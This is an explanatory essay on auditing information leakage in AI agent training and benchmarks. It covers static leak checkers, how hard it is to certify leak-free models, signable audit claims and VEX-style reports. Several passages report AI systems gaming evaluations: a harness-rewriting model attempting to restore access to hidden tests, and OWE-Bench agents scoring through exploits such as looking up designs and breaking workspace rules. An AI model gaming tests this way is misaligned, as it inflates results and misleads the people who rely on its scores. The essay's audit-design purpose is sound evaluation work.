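Fonseca also tested nine pipelines modelled on real market data. The checker accepted all four clean ones and rejected all five leaking ones. A separate two-run test confirmed four of the leaks. It missed the fifth, which involved weekly data releases, because changing the future data didn't alter the decision at any of the sampled times. The market data is proprietary, so other researchers can repeat this test only on synthetic substitutes.

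### Witnesses and certificates

Rice's theorem is about programs with no limit on time or memory. If an agent can receive only a finite number of inputs, an auditor could in principle try them all. Feng and Stiller show that proving the absence of a leak can still be impractical, even when prompt and answer lengths are limited.

BREACH is the problem of deciding whether any allowed prompt can produce a leak under some outcome of the model's random choices. CERTIFY is the problem of deciding whether every allowed prompt leaks with a probability no higher than a stated limit. To prove a breach, an auditor needs only a witness, which is one prompt and one set of random choices that produce a leak. Anyone can check the witness by running the model once with those choices. A certificate, however, has to cover every allowed prompt. A model with a proven breach can still pass certification at a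 limit of 1 per cent if no allowed prompt leaks more than 1 per cent of the time.

For models that make no random choices, Feng and Stiller prove that BREACH is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Certifying that such a model never leaks is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but most computer scientists believe there isn't always a short, easily checked proof that no counterexample exists.

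Randomness probably makes certification harder still when the permitted leak probability is above zero. Even for a single prompt, the auditor may have to calculate what fraction of a huge number of random outcomes would leak. Feng and Stiller show that certification at any fixed limit between 0 and 1 is co-NP^PP-complete, a class of problems that combine this kind of counting with a search, here over prompts.

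These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't show that any particular model is hard to certify. A simple structure can make certification fast. Feng and Stiller give an efficient algorithm for an idealised language model in which every layer except the last processes only short stretches of text, and a single attention head then combines information from the whole text. But they show that with two layers that each process the whole text, certification can become co-NP-complete again. The models in their experiments are far more complicated than either design.

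A trusted filter can avoid much of this difficulty. If it replaces every leaking answer with a safe one, no prompt can produce a leak, however complicated the model is. The equivalent for leakage into an agent is a short function that builds the observation only from permitted fields. The auditor can then prove non-interference without analysing the network, but they still have to check how the program calculates those fields. In the hidden-bit game, for example, a filter that let through the faulty mask would also let through the bit.

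### What a static proof assumes

The proof covers only the listed sources and sinks. Fonseca's checker also relies on someone to declare when each piece of data became available. If a data supplier marks a closing price as available at noon, the checker will accept a strategy that trades on it at noon. The checker doesn't inspect a language model's weights, so it can't detect whether the model learned about later events from its training data. It can, however, reject a pipeline that lets the model search documents with no date limit.

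A proof also depends on the analyser modelling every library function accurately. Fonseca assumes that an operation's result depends only on the values passed to it. Suppose a function rescales prices using a previously saved average of the whole year's prices. Each call appears to use only today's price, but its result also depends on future prices. A checker that relied on Fonseca's assumption would miss the leak even if it applied its rules correctly.

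The deployed code must match the code that the auditor analysed. Fonseca's guarantee covers pipelines written in the paper's small language or faithfully translated into it, but most trading code is written in general-purpose languages such as Python. Fonseca leaves automatic translation to future work, so the translation must be done by hand, and a mistake in it could hide a leak. Even if the translation is perfect, a developer may later change a launch option or update a library, and the proof would then no longer apply to the deployed code.

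The checking software can contain mistakes too. Fonseca's first version took much longer on large pipelines than the theorem predicted, because one routine combined lists inefficiently. Fixing the routine made the running time match the theorem and didn't change any verdicts. A similar mistake in the rule for relabelled data could have made the checker accept a leaking pipeline.

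## What a static audit can claim

Most auditors will have a manifest with a few entries or none, rather than a proof that a leak is absent. They will have to explain that manifest to people who haven't read the code.

A manifest can support the claim that a commit contains a path from the opponent's card to the agent's input, but not that the agent cheats or that the score is inflated. Those claims are about a trained network and a test result, which a static audit doesn't examine. "Cheats" also suggests that the agent broke a rule, which is misleading if the developers put a protected card in its ordinary observation by mistake.

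### Sentences an auditor could sign

The table applies the five claims to the hidden-bit game, in which a faulty action mask reveals the opponent's bit. The run numbers and results are fictitious.

| Claim | What the manifest alone supports | Least further evidence | A sentence an auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | The full claim, once a person has checked the entry against the code | None | "Commit 4e1b7c2 contains a path from the opponent's hidden bit to the network's input, through the action mask." |
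| Delivery | The path would run under the configuration file in the entry | A log of the network's inputs from the real run, or from a rerun with the same code and settings | "In training run 12, the last mask element reached the network's input." |
| Added information | A conditional claim, if the code shows how the value depends on the protected information: "if delivered, the element reveals the bit" | Proof of delivery. If the code leaves the relationship unclear, also recorded games in which the value improves predictions made from permitted inputs | "The mask delivered in run 12 revealed the hidden bit, and the permitted observation did not." |
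| Dependence | Nothing about any particular checkpoint | Through the inputs: two runs of the checkpoint that differ only in the leaked value. Through the weights: networks trained with and without the leak | "Changing only the mask element changed checkpoint 40's action probabilities in 291 of 300 games." |
| Effect | Nothing | The same evaluation with the leak closed, after whatever rerunning, retraining or reselection the leak calls for | "Ten networks trained with the leak won 98 per cent of games on average. Ten trained without it won 50 per cent." |

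Occasionally, an agent's score is evidence of a leak. No strategy that uses only permitted information can win more than half of these games on average, so an agent that wins 970 out of 1,000 almost certainly has access to the bit. The score doesn't establish that the mask is the channel, though, and few real tasks have a known maximum score for agents without leaked information.

If the manifest is empty, the auditor can sign the statement "we found no path among the listed channels with this method". The auditor can sign the stronger statement "no path of the kinds we modelled connects the listed variables to the listed channels" only if the analysis is sound for that scope. The stronger statement also settles the later claims for those channels. Proof that a path exists settles only the first claim.

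A claim about an audit can easily cover more than the audit checked. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw makes a piece of software exploitable. It runs the agents in isolated containers, keeps the answers outside and removes the version history. The paper calls the result a "sealed environment with no path to the answer", then discusses two other possible sources of answers, web searches and the models' memory. The checks of those sources are useful, but the need for them shows that the phrase is true only of the files in the container. "We found no path through the container's files or version history" would have been accurate on its own.

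### Three published statements

Three research teams have published more careful statements about leakage. Each one would lose its justification if a reader shortened it to "no leakage".

*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent while another model repeatedly rewrites its harness, the program that builds the agent's prompts and runs its tools. The rewriting model could put the hidden tests that score the agent's repairs into a prompt. The researchers therefore disabled access to those tests in the first harness and added a gate that rejects new versions if it detects an attempt to restore access. They inspected the code of the five harnesses admitted in their main run and found no access to hidden tests. In a separate search, the gate rejected all six proposed harnesses for attempts to restore access.

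The researchers add that the inspection "does not rule out other information channels" and that six rejections don't give a general success rate for attacks. The small sample supports their caution about the rate. Even if all six proposals were real, independent attempts, a gate that catches only 61 per cent of attempts would have a 5 per cent chance of stopping all six.

The inspection shows that someone looked for one kind of path in five programs and didn't find it. It doesn't cover the shorter comparison runs or the agent trained separately for terminal tasks. It also doesn't show that the weights are free of information from hidden tests, since the training reward depends partly on the share of tests a repair passes. The researchers allow this and evaluate the agent on later tasks. They also acknowledge that the underlying model may have seen some benchmark material during its original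 training, which no inspection of a harness could detect. Their paper doesn't come with a complete, versioned set of files, so a reader can't repeat the inspection from the paper alone.

*RegHarness* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) limits its claim by defining leakage. In its system, language models write programs that move a robot arm, mostly in simulation. Between runs, a coding agent studies the failures and revises the skills those programs call. The simulator holds exact object positions that a camera would not provide, so the researchers had to decide which facts to protect.

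The paper defines leakage as privileged data reaching the text that a model sees during a trial or the code that the robot executes. Privileged data includes object positions, the thresholds in the success check and numbers tuned against the simulator's true values. It doesn't include the final success signal, or constants that someone set after consulting the success code without copying from it. The paper reports that "under this definition we found no leakage".

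Publishing the exclusions makes this statement much more useful than a bare denial, because readers with a different rule can see where they would disagree. The success signal is the most important exclusion. The system checks for success after every step it tests, about 15 times per trial, and ends the trial as soon as the check passes. In 56 of its 260 successes, this check ended the trial after a step the reviewing model had not proposed to keep. The older agent used for comparison also receives the signal, but only about four times per trial. The researchers say they ran no control without the signal, so nobody knows how much it contributed.

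The exclusion for constants is hard to audit from code. The coding agent could read the success checks, and a number tuned against the true values looks exactly like one chosen in a permitted way. For example, the system treats a gripper reading below 0.03 as a sign that the gripper is empty. According to Liu and colleagues, the coding agent took this threshold from gripper readings in earlier runs, which their definition allows. The code contains only the number, so an auditor needs the development records to check where it came from.

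The ban on reading positions directly from the simulator took effect in the fourth of five rounds of revision, so an auditor should also recheck code from the first three rounds against it. Overfitting to one starting arrangement of the tasks seems to have made little difference. The researchers revised the skills using failures from only one arrangement of each task, and the system solved 54 of 60 tasks from that arrangement and between 49 and 53 from each of four others. This doesn't show whether the skills are overfitted to the tasks themselves, because all five arrangements use the same 60 tasks.

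Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven LLM Agent for C-to-Synthesizable-C Conversion and Verification*, make a claim that someone can check almost entirely by reading. Their language-model agents rewrite ordinary C programs so that a hardware-design tool can turn them into circuits. The researchers name four things that must never enter a prompt: the reference solution, stored test labels, manual repairs and the private outputs of competing systems. If *L* is the set of these items and *E*ₖ is the set of items in the prompt at repair round *k*, the claim is

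*L* ∩ *E*ₖ = ∅ for every round *k*

This proposition is one of two described in the paper as "not theorems but auditable implementation-level observations". The program builds each prompt from a schema, which is a fixed list of fields, and no schema has a field for any of the four items. A reader can confirm this from the schemas and the code that fills them, without running a model. If the code matches the description, the claim holds for every program that the system converts.

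A schema doesn't control what its fields contain. Ye and Lin's datasheet prompts, for example, contained paraphrased answers. The prompts of Zhao and colleagues include up to 80 lines of error messages, examples of wrong outputs, and up to three "repair cards" from earlier cases. An example of a wrong output can reveal the right one. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the right output comes from running the original C program, which the agent already has. In that case, the example adds no information for an ideal observer, although reading a value may be easier for a language model than working it out.

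The repair cards need more attention because a leaked repair could pass the manual check. A person checks every card for reference solutions, test labels and manual repairs before it enters the collection. But a card made from the system's own earlier success on the same program would contain a working repair without belonging to any of the four forbidden categories. Each card has a field that limits where the system may retrieve it, and an auditor should check that this field excludes the program under test. The cards raised the success rate from 78.5 to 87.9 per cent on 107 programs. This gain shows that the contents of the cards matter, but it isn't evidence of a leak, because it could come entirely from legitimate general lessons.

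### What the report must state

Software security has a standard way to make limited claims about flaws in code. A company may ship a component with a known vulnerability that nobody can exploit in the finished product. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, says this happens in many cases. The company can then publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a short machine-readable statement about one vulnerability in particular products.

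CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) lists what such a statement must contain. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, although the document notes that it doesn't represent official CISA policy. Every statement has exactly one status: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. Much of the format would suit leakage audits, with some additions. A leakage report should state:

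- Code: the commits of the environment, the training program and the evaluation program, with the versions of outside libraries. VEX accepts a commit as a product identifier.
- Configuration: the settings of the real run, including command-line options. An auditor who saw only the default file should state that.
- Tool: its name, version and rules, and whether it follows implicit flows.
- Protected variables: the full list, and who decided what to protect.
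- Channels examined: each observation field, reward, file, message and selection step that the auditor traced.
- Channels omitted: each one left out, with a reason, and any point where the trail stopped, such as a compiled simulator.
- Findings: for every entry, which of the five claims the evidence supports, and what that evidence is.
- People: who checked each finding, whether they work for the developer, and whether they judged it before seeing anyone else's answer.
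- Version: a date and a number that increases whenever any part of the report changes.

The list of people matters because tools raise false alarms and human reviewers disagree. VEX requires the author to be a person or an organisation and has a separate field for tools. A leakage report should follow the same rule, since a scanner can't answer questions about a finding or withdraw it.

Auditors can easily leave unexamined channels out of a report because there are no findings to list for them. In VEX, anything a document doesn't mention has no default status. Readers should likewise regard a channel that a leakage report doesn't mention as unexamined.

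VEX also requires a reason for "not affected", and CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives five acceptable ones. Two of them apply directly to leakage. One is that the vulnerable code never runs, as when a company keeps an old, unpatched program in case it needs to undo an update. The leakage equivalent is an old observation function that developers keep in a file but that never runs, which is a path without delivery.

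The other reason is that a built-in protection already blocks the flaw. CISA accepts this reason only if the user cannot configure or disable the protection. By that standard, a wrapper that overwrites the faulty mask with ones wouldn't justify closing the entry if a training option could turn the wrapper off.

### Deciding what to do about a finding

An auditor who has confirmed a path can follow these steps.

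1. Check the designers' rules. If the rules permit the information, record that and stop. If nobody wrote a rule, ask the designers before calling the path a leak.
2. Save the existing code, settings, checkpoints and logs. Any later test of the leak's effect will need them.
3. If the repair is cheap and leaves the permitted information intact, make it now, without waiting for proof that a network uses the leak.
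4. List the published results that the path could have affected. If there are none, no test of an old network is necessary.
5. Before alleging that a published result is invalid, measure the leak's effect on it or calculate the largest effect it could have had.
6. If nobody can make the measurement, mark the effect "unresolved" and state what is missing.

The third step saves work because testing a network usually takes more work than correcting code. The faulty mask can be repaired in one line, whereas testing whether the network depends on the leak requires a working copy of the environment, the right checkpoint and, if the result is negative, a positive control. Chen and colleagues apply the same principle in their gate, which rejects a harness for trying to restore access to hidden tests, whether or not the agent would have used them. After the repair, the developer should report new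 scores under the new commit, separately from the old ones.

Closing a leak in the training data may mean discarding a network that took weeks to train. The developer should still correct the code before the next run, but it makes sense to test the existing network before throwing it away.

The fifth step doesn't always need an experiment; a simple calculation can be enough. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests engineering skills, reviewed all 2,912 trials on its leaderboard, 208 for each of 14 models, and identified eight scores that agents had obtained through exploits. In six, the agents had looked up a design, and in two they had broken rules about their workspace. When *OWE-Bench* set all eight scores to zero, no model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and no rank changed.

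A score of zero assumes that the agent would have earned nothing without the exploit. If it would have earned something, the true overstatement is smaller, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the overstatement from the exploits the reviewers found. The developers could therefore report that these exploits didn't affect the ranking, even though they never measured how much the two workspace violations added to the scores. The calculation can't cover exploits the reviewers missed, and the developers warn that "zero observed attempts does not establish absence of exploit behavior".

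An outside auditor often can't complete the fifth step because the developer hasn't released the weights. If the developer lets people query the agent, the auditor can still change the leaked value and compare the agent's actions. The developer could also run this comparison and publish the logs. But if the leak influenced training, someone has to train a new network, which usually only the developer can do.

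"Unresolved" differs slightly from the VEX status "under investigation", which CISA expects to change once the investigation ends. A leakage finding may stay unresolved permanently, for example if the developer has deleted the checkpoint. The entry should therefore name the missing evidence, as in "unresolved: the developer has not released checkpoint 40 or its input logs". Otherwise, some readers will assume that leakage occurred and others that it was ruled out.

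### When a developer replies that it is only a path

Developers could exploit this caution. When an auditor reports a path, the developer could reply that nobody has shown that the network uses it, and leave the code unchanged.

The developer's reply may be true, but it isn't a reason to leave the code alone. The developer is rebutting a claim about the score, which a careful auditor hasn't made. A path can justify a repair even when it supports no claim about the network. In the hidden-bit game, the rules make all three actions legal, so a mask that varies with the bit is wrong even if every existing checkpoint ignores it, and a later checkpoint might use it.

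Auditors can make a leakage finding harder to dismiss by recommending an action, as VEX requires of an "affected" statement: "Commit 4e1b7c2 contains a path from the hidden bit to the network's input. Correct line 24 of game.py before the next training run. Nobody has tested whether the published checkpoint depends on the bit." A developer who declines the repair should have to give a reason and evidence for it, as a company must when it declares a product "not affected". Others can still challenge the reason, even if it is a good one. CISA's guidance states that VEX statuses are not meant as "a discussion-ending declaration" and that readers may choose whether to accept them.

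A developer who publishes a score as a measure of play without the opponent's cards is claiming that those cards didn't help. If the auditor can show that the cards reached the network during the evaluation, that claim is unsupported, though not disproved. The auditor can then write "the developer has not shown that the agent earned this score without the opponent's cards". This is much harder to dismiss than "possible leak", and the auditor doesn't need access to the weights to say it.

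An auditor who claims more than the existence of a leak path could help the developer. Suppose the auditor writes that the score is inflated, and a new network trained without the leak gets the same score. The developer can then correctly say that the claim was refuted, and many readers will assume that the leak path doesn't exist either.

A developer who has the only copy of the weights may prefer to leave a finding unresolved rather than test it, and careful wording can't fix that. Benchmark maintainers and journals have more power, because they could refuse to list a score with a confirmed delivery until the developer runs the test or provides enough access for someone else to run it.
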